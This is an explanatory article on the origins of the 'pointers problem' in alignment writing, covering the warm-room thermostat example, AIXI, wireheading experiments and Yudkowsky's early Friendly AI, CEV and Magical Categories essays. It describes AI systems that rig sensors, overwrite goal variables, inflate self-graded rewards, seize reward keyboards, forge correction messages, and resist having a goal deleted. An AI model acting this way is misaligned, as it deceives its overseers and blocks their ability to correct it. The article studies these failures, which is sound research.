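# Origins of the pointers problem in early AI alignment writing

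## What it means for a goal to refer to something

The pointers problem arises in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A person states a goal in human concepts ("keep the room warm"), but the machine pursues it using an internal model of the world that may contain quite different concepts. The problem is to determine what in the world, if anything, the words of the goal then refer to. The alignment researcher John Wentworth defined it in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), taking the name from earlier posts by fellow researcher Abram Demski. The question is older than that name, and a more general label covering all its versions is the value-reference problem.

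### Utility functions and world models

Most writing on the subject describes agents in the language of decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the products. The probabilities come from the agent's world model, an internal representation of its surroundings that it uses to predict the effects of its actions.

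An ontology is the kinds of things and states that a world model contains. One model of a bedroom might contain a bed, a window and some air at 20 degrees. Another might contain only molecules with positions and speeds, and no entry for "bedroom" or "temperature". Both could make good predictions about the bedroom, but only the first contains temperature, so an instruction about the bedroom's temperature must be translated for the second.

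Nearly everything in either model is a latent variable, meaning a quantity the agent infers from observations and never observes directly. Trees are latent variables for people, as *The Pointers Problem* notes. Eyes take in light, and the brain infers a tree. Even a perfect reasoner with a video feed could not work out the position of every atom in the trunk.

### The warm room

Suppose an engineer builds a machine to keep a room at 20 degrees Celsius. It has a wall thermometer, a heater, a robot arm and a computer. The computer's world model includes a variable labelled "room temperature", which it estimates from the thermometer reading, the heater's output and the weather outside. The machine's goal could be about the reading, the variable, or the actual air temperature. The difference seems unimportant when all three are at 20, but it matters a good deal when the machine starts up on a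 cold night and the air is at 12 degrees.

| What happens | Thermometer reading | Variable in the model | Air in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heater warms the room | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The arm holds a lamp to the thermometer, and the model allows for the lamp | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| The program writes 20 into the variable | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| The heater warms the room, but the thermometer reads 8 degrees low and the model has no record of the fault | 12 | 12 | 20 |

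If the goal is about the reading, the lamp works as well as the heater, and faster. If it is about the variable, overwriting one number in memory is enough. Both tricks fail only if the goal is about the air. Even then, the machine can miss its goal because it is wrong about the air. With the broken thermometer, nothing inside the machine registers that the air has reached 20, so the heater will run until the air is at 28.

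A goal about the air differs from a goal about the variable, even though the machine has contact with the air only through its instruments and its model. Let *m* be the number that the variable will hold after an action *a*, let *T* be the temperature of the air after it, and let the utility be *u*(*x*) = −(*x* − 20)². A machine with a goal about the variable picks the action that maximises E[*u*(*m*) | *a*], the expected utility of the stored number. A machine with a goal about the air maximises E[*u*(*T*) | *a*]. Both compute these expectations with their current model. For the action "write 20 into the variable", that model predicts *m* = 20 and *T* = 12, so the action scores 0 on the first calculation and −64 on the second. Only the machine with the goal about the air has a reason to fetch another thermometer, because correcting its temperature estimate would help it heat the room by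 the right amount.

If the machine has no arm and no access to memory, it can reach 20 only by heating. All three goals then produce the same behaviour, so an engineer could not tell which one it had by watching it. *Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, gives a similar example in which the designers want an agent to put an apricot on a plate. The agent receives a camera image, and a reward when a human observer sees the apricot and presses a button. The reward matches the presence of a real apricot until the agent can make a convincing fake, seize the button, change what the button does to its input, or take over the input channel. Testing a weak agent therefore reveals little about how a stronger one with the same training would behave.

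The formula with *T* in it still doesn't explain what makes *T* refer to the air, or to the air in this room in particular. *T* is an entry in the model too. The engineer labelled it "air temperature", but the label doesn't affect how the program runs.

Philosophers had a partial answer before alignment researchers needed one. In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett asked what the states of an ordinary thermostat are about. The mechanism has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and with different inputs and outputs it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If one of its states is about a particular boiler, Dennett argues, that is because someone attached the device to that boiler. Suppose the device is then given a camera, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs its internal organisation would suit,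 until only one interpretation is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. Even for a human being, which boiler a belief is about depends partly on facts outside the head, namely where the person is.

This rules out the trains and water tanks. It is less helpful for the warm room, because the reading, the variable and the air all belong to the same room, and a richer machine is connected to all three. Adding the robot arm gave the machine a way to get one of them without the others, but did not settle which one the goal was about.

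### AIXI and wireheading

The usual theoretical example of an agent whose goal is about its inputs is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. At each step it receives a reward, which is a number, along with its other observations. It predicts future inputs using every computable program that would have produced its inputs so far, and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer can run AIXI, but it remains a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, 2026) places "Universal AI", the theory built around AIXI, at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence.

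In the warm room example, AIXI's goal is about the thermometer reading. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function that can assign a number to each possible history of actions and inputs. This allows far more goals, but a history contains only what the agent did and what reached its sensors. Two worlds that produce the same history therefore get the same utility, even if the room is warm in one and freezing in the other. An engineer could write a utility function that estimates the air temperature from the whole history, but the agent's goal would then be about that estimate rather than the temperature itself.

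Even "reward" can refer to more than one thing. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that entertains several hypotheses about where its reward comes from. The reward might equal whatever number someone types at a certain keyboard, or it might be a function of the pixels that some camera records. On a more benign hypothesis, the reward depends on satisfying the operators, so seizing the keyboard would earn little. An agent that weighs its hypotheses by probability would gain from trying to seize the keyboard, because it would find out which hypothesis is right. The paper proposes an agent that rates each plan by the worst of the hypotheses it takes seriously, and so leaves the keyboard alone without ever having to learn what its reward refers to.

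An agent wireheads when it raises the signal or estimate that stands for success without bringing about the success itself. The word goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food, as Africa and Ting (2025) recount in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) provides a notation for it. If *s* is the state of the world and *u\**(*s*) its true utility, the agent sees only *r* = *d*ₛ(*u\**(*s*)), where *d*ₛ is the effect of that state on the signal. If the agent rigs its sensor to report 1, *d*ₛ returns 1 for every input, and *r* no longer carries any information about *s*. Usage varies, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) associates the word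 with tampering with the program that computes the reward, or with that program's output. The lamp instead corrupts the program's input.

This also happens in working systems. Africa and Ting trained two small language models on several tasks, including summarising news articles, and in one condition used each model's grade for its own work as its reward. On summaries, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, raised its reward to about 0.95 while its accuracy was near 0.05. With an outside score as the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Some of the inflation was overconfidence, since the models still overrated their summaries by roughly 0.55 when their grades didn't affect the reward, compared with 0.92 when they did. "Accuracy" here meant a ROUGE score, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, so it was also a proxy for the quality of the summaries.

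Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a case closer to the overwritten variable. Agents in a small grid world had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and they earned extra reward for relieving three internal "needs", which were just numbers. Without a shortcut, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs. With an added action that reset the needs to zero, they solved it in 2 of 80. Metoyer calculated that, on every layout he sampled, the best course under that same reward was to press reset once or twice and still reach the goal, which suggests that the reward had not made the numbers the real goal. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random and scored badly even on that reward, so what training produced differed from what the reward specified.

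### Content and reference

Early writing on machine goals often treated two questions as one. The first, about content, is how long a description of the goal must be to include everything important. The second, about reference, is what connects that description to real things.

The content of the warm-room goal is easy to specify. "Keep the air in this room at 20 degrees" is nearly complete, and needs only a paragraph about where in the room to measure and how fast to heat. But that paragraph would not rule out the lamp. The engineer can add "the actual air, not the reading", but something must then connect the words "actual air" to the air, and the machine still has access to the air only through the same instruments and the same model. Adding a second thermometer usefully makes cheating harder, but the goal is still about readings, now two instead of one. Arbital makes the same objection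 to adding a signal that reports tampering, since a capable enough agent will at some point be able to tamper with that signal too.

A goal can also be easy to refer to but require a long description. Suppose a program's goal is for a certain block of its computer's memory to hold a particular sequence of a million random digits. Random digits almost never have a description shorter than the digits themselves, so describing this goal takes about 3.3 million bits. But the program has no trouble referring to the block, because it has the block's numerical address, the hardware uses that address to reach the memory cells, and the program can compare their contents with the sequence digit by digit.

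The word "pointer" comes from programming, where it means a stored address that a program uses to find something in memory. Copying the address does not copy what is stored there.

No hardware connects the words "room air" to the air itself, so it is hard to make a machine's goal refer to the air. It is also hard to describe everything people want from a room, and most of what they want raises both problems. The grandmother is cold at 20 degrees, the piano cracks if the air gets too dry, the baby sleeps next to the heater, and nobody wants to pay to heat an empty house. A family that tried to write all this down would still be remembering things a month later. Even if they finished the list, a machine whose goal is about readings would only make the readings satisfy it. If an engineer made the goal refer to the real air but specified only "20 degrees", the machine would hold the air at 20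 while the piano cracked. The family gets a bad room either way, which may be why the two problems were so easy to confuse. A rough test is whether giving the same machine a longer description would have prevented the harm. It would have saved the piano, but it would not have helped when a lamp warmed the sensor and made the reading wrong.

Africa and Ting make a similar distinction between reward hacking, a term they use broadly, and wireheading. In reward hacking, the reward measures what its designers built it to measure, but that measure captures their aim badly, and the remedy is a better specification. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement, and the remedy is a design in which agents cannot control their own reward signals. This distinction is close to the one between a goal's content and its reference, but not the same. One of their examples of reward hacking is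 a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. A longer definition of grasping would not have helped, because the designers' idea of a grasp was already complete and the training had tied it to a camera image.

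## 2001 to 2004: Goals as guesses about something outside the program

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early work on machine goals dealt directly with reference, though it is less well known than his later essays on wishes that go wrong. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length design document for the non-profit Singularity Institute, he asked how an AI could keep benefiting people even if its programmers had made mistakes in writing its goals. He called such a system "Friendly", and used "Friendliness" for whatever its goals ought to contain. He proposed that the program treat its goals as guesses about Friendliness, which it could revise as it learned more.

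### Why a fixed goal resists correction

Suppose an AI has three final goals, G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers decide that G3 was a mistake. If the AI lets them delete G3, its future self will pursue only two of its three present goals, so it stops them in order to keep all three. It does this even without malice, because its list of goals is correct by definition and any change to the list counts as a loss.

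Goals that are only means to other goals don't have this problem. If the AI pursues S1 only because it expects S1 to bring about G1, and then learns that it won't, the AI loses nothing by dropping S1. It can even work out beforehand that it should drop S1 if it finds evidence that S1 won't work. Yudkowsky wanted final goals to be equally easy to give up, which requires something that a final goal can be wrong about.

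Yudkowsky wrote a comic dialogue arguing against trying to repair an AI's goals by adding a higher goal of satisfying the programmers. In it, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. When he objects, the AI infers that its real goal must be his satisfaction with its goals, and it offers to rewire his brain. He protests that he cares about the things he is satisfied with, not the satisfaction itself. The AI agrees that he dislikes the plan now, but says the rewiring will soon make him completely satisfied with it.

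### External reference semantics

Yudkowsky distinguished three things that an AI might be trying to achieve. First, it might be trying to achieve whatever its memory stores under the label "Friendliness". It could then succeed by storing something easier there, as the heating machine could write 20 into its temperature variable. Second, it might be trying to achieve the particular items now on the stored list, such as fulfilling requests. The AI would then gain nothing by rewriting the list, because a future spent on something easier would score badly by the present list. But the programmers couldn't improve the list either, for the same reason that protected G3. Third, it might be trying to achieve something outside itself, and treat the stored list as its current best description of that thing. Yudkowsky preferred this arrangement, which he called external reference semantics.

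Programmers' statements are then evidence about Friendliness, in the way that a thermometer reading is evidence about the air. Yudkowsky gave an example with numbers. An AI thinks it 90% likely that some action X is Friendly, and it has a view about how often programmers comment on such things and how often they get them wrong. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, it expects these:

| | Programmer says X is Friendly | Programmer says X is unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
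|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmer types that X is unFriendly, only the 9,009 worlds in the middle column remain. X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them, so the AI's probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.9%. If the programmer says nothing, the probability that X is Friendly rises from 90% to about 95%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about bad actions.

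The same table shows why the AI has a reason to accept correction. If it does X whatever the programmers say, it chooses wrongly in 10,000 worlds. If it does X unless they object, it chooses wrongly in 1,009: the 1,000 in which X is unFriendly and nobody objects, plus the 9 in which they object by mistake. Listening reduces its error rate from 10% to about 1%, so an AI that cares about Friendliness itself would want to keep the keyboard connected.

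A machine that treats its goals as guesses about what people want would also have no reason to forge their messages. Suppose a household machine knows that the family wants either the lights off or the room warm, thinks the two equally likely, and can do only one. Turning off the lights always works, but the heater works half the time. If the machine asks and gets an honest answer, it has a 75% chance of giving the family what they want. If it types "lights off" into its own keyboard and obeys, the chance is 50%, because the family may have wanted heat. A different machine might have two goals whose strengths are adjusted by messages, and judge each future by the strengths in force at the time. By that standard, forging the "lights off" message and obeying it is certain to succeed.

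Yudkowsky warned about this second design, in which a system attaches numbers to its goals and updates them when messages arrive, but still pursues the messages themselves. He pointed out that "probabilistic" goals, taken alone, have the same structure as goals with adjustable strengths, so labeling the numbers as probabilities is not enough. The machine must also judge a plan by what the messages are evidence of, rather than by which messages it will receive.

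Another of the dialogues shows that willingness to accept correction is not quite enough. An improved AI agrees to revise its goals, but it has already transformed the American Midwest while the programmer was talking. In the last version, the AI has learned that a ten-second delay does little harm and a wrong guess may do a great deal, so it asks before acting.

### What makes a statement evidence

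Yudkowsky himself used the comparison with pointers. He warned against imagining external reference as "a magical C++ pointer that can never be dereferenced", that is, never followed to the thing it points to. An AI that tries to look up what its concept of the sky refers to will find only more of its own mental contents. He replied that a concept in ordinary use is already about its object, and that thinking about the concept as a concept is the special case. The AI has to distinguish using a concept from thinking about it and apply different rules to each, so that it does not count changing "blue" to "green" in memory as changing the sky.

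This works well for the sky, because the sky affects what the AI sees. If an AI decides that a hot stove is cool, it will predict a cool reading from its sensors and get a hot one. But no sensor measures Friendliness, so the only predictions that can fail there are about people, such as what the programmers will type.

That still allows an AI to hypothesize that Friendliness is whatever someone types, just as an agent can about its reward. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a traffic AI that pursues "Travelness" and has been told, one vehicle at a time, to move thousands of vehicles at 40 miles per hour. He thought it would almost certainly form some expectation about the next vehicle before anyone typed anything. To avoid this, it would have to believe that Travelness comes into being as the programmer speaks and that nothing in the programmer's head beforehand affects it, which he considered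 an exotic belief. It seems less exotic for a program that has learned about Travelness only through a keyboard, and "whatever gets typed" is a very short hypothesis.

He also proposed training the AI to make the distinction. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", then corrects the spelling and explains that her finger slipped. An AI that understands the explanation has a reason to separate what she meant from what she typed. Later she corrects errors of fact, and then errors of reasoning. This is a good way to teach an AI that programmers make mistakes, but it doesn't rule out the keyboard hypothesis. Every correction is also typed, so they are all consistent with the goal "whatever the latest message says".

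The document's companion ideas try to direct the AI toward the causes of the programmer's statements rather than the statements themselves. A "shaper" is something that produces or changes moral judgements, such as the demand that unequal treatment have a reason. An AI that learns the shapers can notice when a programmer's verdict came from a sound principle and a false belief about the facts, and correct the verdict. When a programmer thinks something is a good idea but can't fully explain why, an "anchor" refers to whatever was going on in her mind when she made the judgement. The AI could investigate by asking her questions or, in principle, by scanning her brain, so the anchor at least refers to a physical fact.

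"Causal validity semantics" applies the same treatment to the whole AI. The AI regards its code and goals as the product of what its makers intended, and regards a typo, a design error or a bit flipped by radiation as interference to undo. This also addresses a weakness in the case for accepting correction, which is only as strong as the AI's trust in its programmers. At first it trusts them because they told it to. Yudkowsky thought this circularity was harmless if the programmers really are reliable. But if the AI finds independent grounds for a 0.2% chance that they have systematically overstated their confidence, nothing they say can raise its confidence above 99.8%, and discovering a lie could damage its trust far more. He hoped that an AI which concluded that human moral thinking was fundamentally wrong would see that its own purpose came from that thinking, and so would not pursue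 a purpose of its own.

Tracing a goal back through its causes has to stop somewhere, because the early universe contained no intentions to be faithful to. Yudkowsky stopped at the psychology that nearly all humans share, with errors corrected and the programmers' personal quirks removed. He admitted he was "slightly shaky" on how validity could begin.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky (2004) replaced that stopping point with a different one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The paper begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. Under his proposal, an AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were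 more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, and should act where those wishes agree.

The extrapolation specifies values indirectly, as a will can leave a house to "my eldest grandchild" without naming anyone. Programmers therefore don't have to list the values themselves. Yudkowsky thought any such list would leave out most of what mattered, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and ten commandments could capture at most ten. The extrapolation is also only an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure whose output may be a better procedure or something else entirely, so the programmers don't need to get the method exactly right either.

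The programmers' statements also lost their special standing. In the 2001 design, the AI learned about Friendliness chiefly from what its programmers told it. In the 2004 design, it would model human minds, perhaps from complete brain readouts, and estimate how each would change if it gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or developed its opinions over fifty years. Yudkowsky wanted to set up the question so that approximating the answer would be "a question of simple fact". For example, an AI might report 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposition under perfect extrapolation.

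Such a fact is less certain to exist for the harder questions than for Fred's boxes. Fred lacks one piece of information, and giving it to him barely changes him. Someone who studies philosophy for fifty years might end up with different values depending on which book they read first. Yudkowsky called this unpredictability "spread", and accepted that too much of it would defeat the proposal. In that case he wanted the AI to call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. He also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

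### What a machine would need

Yudkowsky gave no formula for a goal of this kind, but one is easy to write. Let *θ* be a candidate description of what people value, *D* everything the program has observed, and *U*_*θ*(*x*) the value of outcome *x* if *θ* is correct. The program takes the action *a* that maximises Σ_*θ* P(*θ* | *D*) E[*U*_*θ*(*x*) | *a*], the sum of the action's expected value under each candidate, weighted by that candidate's probability.

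Each *U*_*θ* has to score outcomes as the program's world model represents them. "Don't override people's choices" gives a score only if some parts of that model count as people and others as choices. Calculating P(*θ* | *D*) also requires a theory of how the observations depend on *θ*. For the 2001 design, that means identifying the programmers and specifying how their beliefs affect what they type. Yudkowsky had them type in that "the objects called 'programmers'" know about Friendliness. The word "programmers" then needs a referent too, although people who press keys are easier to identify than Friendliness.

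The formula also assumes that one candidate is correct, which a probability distribution does not establish. Extrapolated volition is meant to establish it by defining the correct candidate as the result of a process applied to human minds. For that definition to guide a machine, someone would have to specify which physical systems are the minds, what counts as adding knowledge to a mind without otherwise changing it, and how to identify a wish in the result. Yudkowsky knew that a label would not specify these things. He wrote that one could call a procedure volition-extrapolating even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the waving of the leaves.

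Yudkowsky said he had not solved this. His 2004 essay divides Friendly AI into three problems: keeping a goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, choosing a good goal, and finding a framework for goals that doesn't end in disaster. Extrapolated volition is his proposal for choosing the goal. He called the framework "the hard part". One of his examples was an AI whose goal is a reward button, and it fills the solar system with ever-larger stored totals of reward. This is wireheading, and choosing better values would not prevent it. His division comes close to separating the content of a goal from its reference, although he did not use those terms and the hard part included other failures.

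### Yudkowsky's later verdict

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that his younger self "didn't get the theory right on his first try, not even close", though he could see the foundations of extrapolated volition in that early theory. He did not name the 2001 document, but he described the problem it addressed, which was how to give an AI a goal that programmers can correct and that stays correctable as the AI modifies itself. He added that everything he had tried to write in the previous three years no longer matched his thinking by the time he published it, and that the new essay had gone out of date in two days.

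His standard of proof had also risen. In a 2005 mailing-list post, *Technical definitions of FAI*, he asked for a tested model that, given an AI's code, starting data and working hardware, assigned essentially all probability to Friendly outcomes. The 2001 design had dialogues and worked examples but no such model. On his personal website, he later advised readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

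Some readers kept using *Creating Friendly AI* (CFAI). In an online discussion titled *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, one contributor said it was obsolete and had largely been replaced by extrapolated volition, while another said they knew people at the Singularity Institute who thought it made important points found nowhere else. Abram Demski returned to it in 2021.

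## 2007 to 2011: Wishes, categories and the complexity of value

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky largely assumed that a good goal is too long to write down. He argued for this in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (24 November 2007), a post on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog to which he and the economist Robin Hanson contributed.

### The Outcome Pump

The essay's example is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device with a tiny time machine inside and no AI or other mind. Its owner enters a condition, and if events don't meet it, the pump resets time and events run again. Connected to a coin and set to "heads", it makes the next flip come up heads. The owner can also enter a future function, which gives each outcome its own probability of a reset. If the pump resets 99% of the time after heads and 1% after tails, the odds move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

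Suppose outcome *i* would ordinarily happen with probability *p*ᵢ, and the pump does not reset when it happens with probability *k*ᵢ. With the pump on, the outcome's probability is *p*ᵢ*k*ᵢ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*k*ⱼ. A very unlikely event can become nearly certain if the pump almost always resets every other outcome.

In the story, a fire has trapped the pump owner's elderly mother in a building, and the owner, who uses a wheelchair, can't go in after her. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. The owner holds up a photograph of her head and shoulders, has the software extend the match to the rest of her body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body out of the building at high speed.

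Yudkowsky gives no figures for the fire, so the ones below are invented. In them, the chance of no reset rises tenfold with every 10 metres.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Ordinary probability | Distance from centre | Chance of no reset | Product | Probability with the pump on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 0.9 | 0 m | 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.01% |
| A firefighter carries her out | 0.1 | 30 m | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% |
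| The gas main explodes | 0.000001 | 100 m | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁸ | 99% |

Without the pump, the explosion is 100,000 times less likely than the rescue. But the explosion throws her 70 metres further, so the pump is ten million times more likely to keep that outcome, which makes the explosion 100 times more likely than the rescue overall.

A gentler function would have done better. If the chance of no reset rose tenfold with every 20 metres, the probabilities would be 76% for the rescue, 22% for staying inside and 2% for the explosion. But to choose that function, the owner would need to know roughly how likely the explosion and every other violent way out of the building were.

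The owner could instead forbid explosions by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. In Yudkowsky's next version, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He then drafts a contract-style wish that rules out explosions, crumbling walls, and rescue workers who wait for the fire to burn out before bringing out the body. Each clause excludes an outcome that the owner could have judged bad by picturing it. If the owner kept adding clauses, the wish would eventually become a table with a judgment for every possible course of events.

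A human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building, so people don't notice how much they have left out. Yudkowsky compares this to some early biologists who considered only the solutions they would have liked. They expected animals to evolve to breed with restraint if selection favoured groups with small populations. When researchers applied that selection in the laboratory, the animals became cannibals and ate immature females in particular.

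A full statement of what the owner wants would cover the mother's survival, her health and her state of mind, and also what it is acceptable to sacrifice for them. Sacrificing the family dog is acceptable, but perhaps sacrificing a convicted murderer isn't. Nobody can tell beforehand which of these judgements will matter in a particular fire. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He measures the size by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. He says that length is finite but not small for all the judgements one brain would make. The only safe wish-granter already shares the wisher's standards, so the wisher doesn't need to say anything.

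One reader of the essay objected that if he had no other way to save his mother, he would use the pump anyway, since ruling out even some of the bad outcomes improves her chances. Another replied that the losses in a fire are limited, while those from a superintelligent AI are almost unlimited. The conclusion that there is "no safe wish" therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the length of the wish.

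The other objection was that a genie could be safe without an exact copy of anyone's morality if the preferences that are hard to work out are usually the ones that matter least. For example, a genie might have to choose between a 200-year life with a 20% chance of a painful death and a 201-year life with a 21% chance. It could easily get this reader's preference wrong, but he would hardly mind. He would mind very much if it made him live longer by turning him into a fungal colony, but anyone could predict that.

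### What the story takes for granted

The pump's target is the distance between a body and a point, which its scanners can measure. The story doesn't address whether the measurement is right, although the pump acts only on what its sensors report. In the coin example, it resets until it "sees" heads. A scanner fault that put the mother at 100 metres while she was still inside would therefore count as a success. If such faults happened in one fire in 10,000, they would be 100 times as likely as the explosion in the table, and the mother would burn.

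Yudkowsky leaves such faults out, so the problem in the story lies only in the content of the future function. The owner gets exactly what the function describes, but the description omits nearly everything the owner cares about. A longer description would have prevented the explosion. In a note he added in 2024, Yudkowsky insists that the essay is about how complex human values are, not about what an AI could understand.

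The pump's Emergency Regret Button does involve reference. Every future function makes a reset nearly certain if the owner presses the button. After the explosion, the owner reaches for it, but a burning beam falls from the sky and kills them first. The button was meant to detect regret, but the pump selects against presses, which the owner's death also prevents. The warm-room machine similarly substituted a signal for what it was meant to measure when it held a lamp to its thermometer.

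The owner would also face a problem of reference in trying to write the longer wish. The scanners register shapes and positions, so to enter "alive" or "not terrified", someone would have to specify which shapes and positions count as being alive or terrified. The pump has no setting for that. The essay doesn't discuss how anyone would do this, and its argument about length doesn't depend on it.

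### Smiling faces

A dispute over specifying a category by examples had begun a year earlier. In a 2001 article, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed machines whose basic emotion would be "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, given enough power, would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces.

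Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that the scenario contradicts itself. He argued that it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face, which even a simple neural network can learn to do.

In a 2006 mailing-list message, *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing discrimination from classification. Discriminating between two images means detecting that they differ, which a program can do by comparing pixels, while classifying them means deciding which differences matter. A superintelligence would notice that a molecular smiley is not a human face, and also that two photographs of the same smiling woman differ slightly. But noticing these differences doesn't determine which images belong in the category its makers had in mind.

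He developed the argument in *Magical Categories* (August 2008), with a small set of labelled examples that fit two different rules:

| Item | Label in training | Rule A: human smiles | Rule B: smile shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three photographed smiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | No | No | No |
| A fourth photographed smile | None | Yes | Yes |
| A molecular smiley face | None | No | Yes |
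| A galaxy | None | No | No |

Both rules fit every label, so a learner that adopts rule B makes no mistakes on its training data. Hibbard would prefer rule A, but nothing in the examples identifies it as the right one.

A set of examples usually fits an enormous number of rules. There are 16 possible black-and-white pictures of four pixels, and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. After someone labels ten of the pictures, 64 ways remain, and each unlabeled picture is a smile in 32 of them and a non-smile in the other 32. For pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, there are 2 to the power 65,536 pictures, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 to the power of that number. A learner can generalize from examples to new cases only through its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others, and the hope is that this bias resembles its teacher's.

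### Tanks and clouds

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story that people in AI had told for years. US Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. They test it on another 100 photographs, and it sorts every one correctly. But when the Pentagon tries the network on its own pictures, the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

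He said he had never found an original source and that the story might not be true. In the comments under the essay, the writer Gwern Branwen later described his own search, in which the earliest clear version he could find in print was from 2000. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a version in 2011 in which the clue was the exposure of the film. Ed Fredkin, another early computer scientist, recalled about fifty years later suggesting that a network might be responding to a difference in lighting, which is much less than the full story. Branwen suspected the story was a legend. A 1996 textbook that someone else had cited as the source described a different failure, which makes the same point and has a reference. In that example, a system for recognising aircraft had learned to find the darkest part of the image and became confused when a plane flew near the ground.

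One reader objected that if all rules that fit the data were equally good, learning from examples could never work, yet it often does, partly because learners favour simpler rules. Another reader asked whether "tank" or "cloudy" is simpler. An anti-tank unit and a solar power company would want opposite answers from the same photographs, and a preference for simplicity can't produce both answers.

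The first reader's point still has some merit, because knowing how many rules are possible isn't enough to predict how often a real learner will pick a bad one. Yudkowsky himself misjudged this for chess. His example of naive 1950s thinking was the idea of training a neural network on won and lost games so it could produce winning ones. About sixteen years later, a commenter pointed out that neural networks now learn chess from records of games.

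### How this differs from the burning building

In the tank story, the Army wants to detect tanks, and that description of its goal is complete. The failure is in the connection between the word "tank" and actual tanks, because every picture of a tank and every picture of a cloudy day was labeled "yes". Yudkowsky describes the labels as a shadow that the intended concept casts on the data, and many concepts can cast the same shadow. He calls Friendly AI a problem of communication, in which people have to transmit the boundaries of their categories. This problem is much closer to a question about reference than anything in the fire story.

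Yudkowsky also thought that the boundaries people draw depend on what they value. This part of the argument is about content. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard excludes the molecular smileys because he knows what he wants the AI to do. Some boundaries don't exist until a new case forces people to draw them. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose feeding tube was the subject of a long court battle. An AI that had learned to tell living people from dead people using examples from ancient Greece would have no information about her case, because nobody there was on life support.

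The essay also treats a concept as a way of sorting images, so it doesn't address the question of the lamp and the thermometer. Yudkowsky instead supposes that the AI learns exactly what Hibbard means by a human smile. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful, it removes their faces, wires them into permanent smiles and starts making copies. This is again an error of content, because a smile was a poor description of happiness to begin with.

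Hibbard had changed his proposal by then. In 2004 he suggested that people's expressions of agreement should correct the AI's definition of happiness, and in 2006 he told Yudkowsky that he no longer wanted recognition of humans to be fixed in advance. He also offered other conditions, such as counting every dead person as maximally unhappy so that the AI would have no motive to kill unhappy people. He had some reason to complain that Yudkowsky kept quoting the 2001 version. But the condition about dead people is a patch, much like the clause against explosions. Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that using agreement would lead the AI to mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes.

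Another comment under *Magical Categories* gives a better answer to Hibbard's charge of contradiction than the galaxy of smileys does. People can know that something is a substitute and still want it. They enjoy diet drinks knowing they aren't fruit juice, television comedies knowing the characters aren't their friends, and photographs of babies knowing they aren't babies.

### Would a machine find the right categories by itself?

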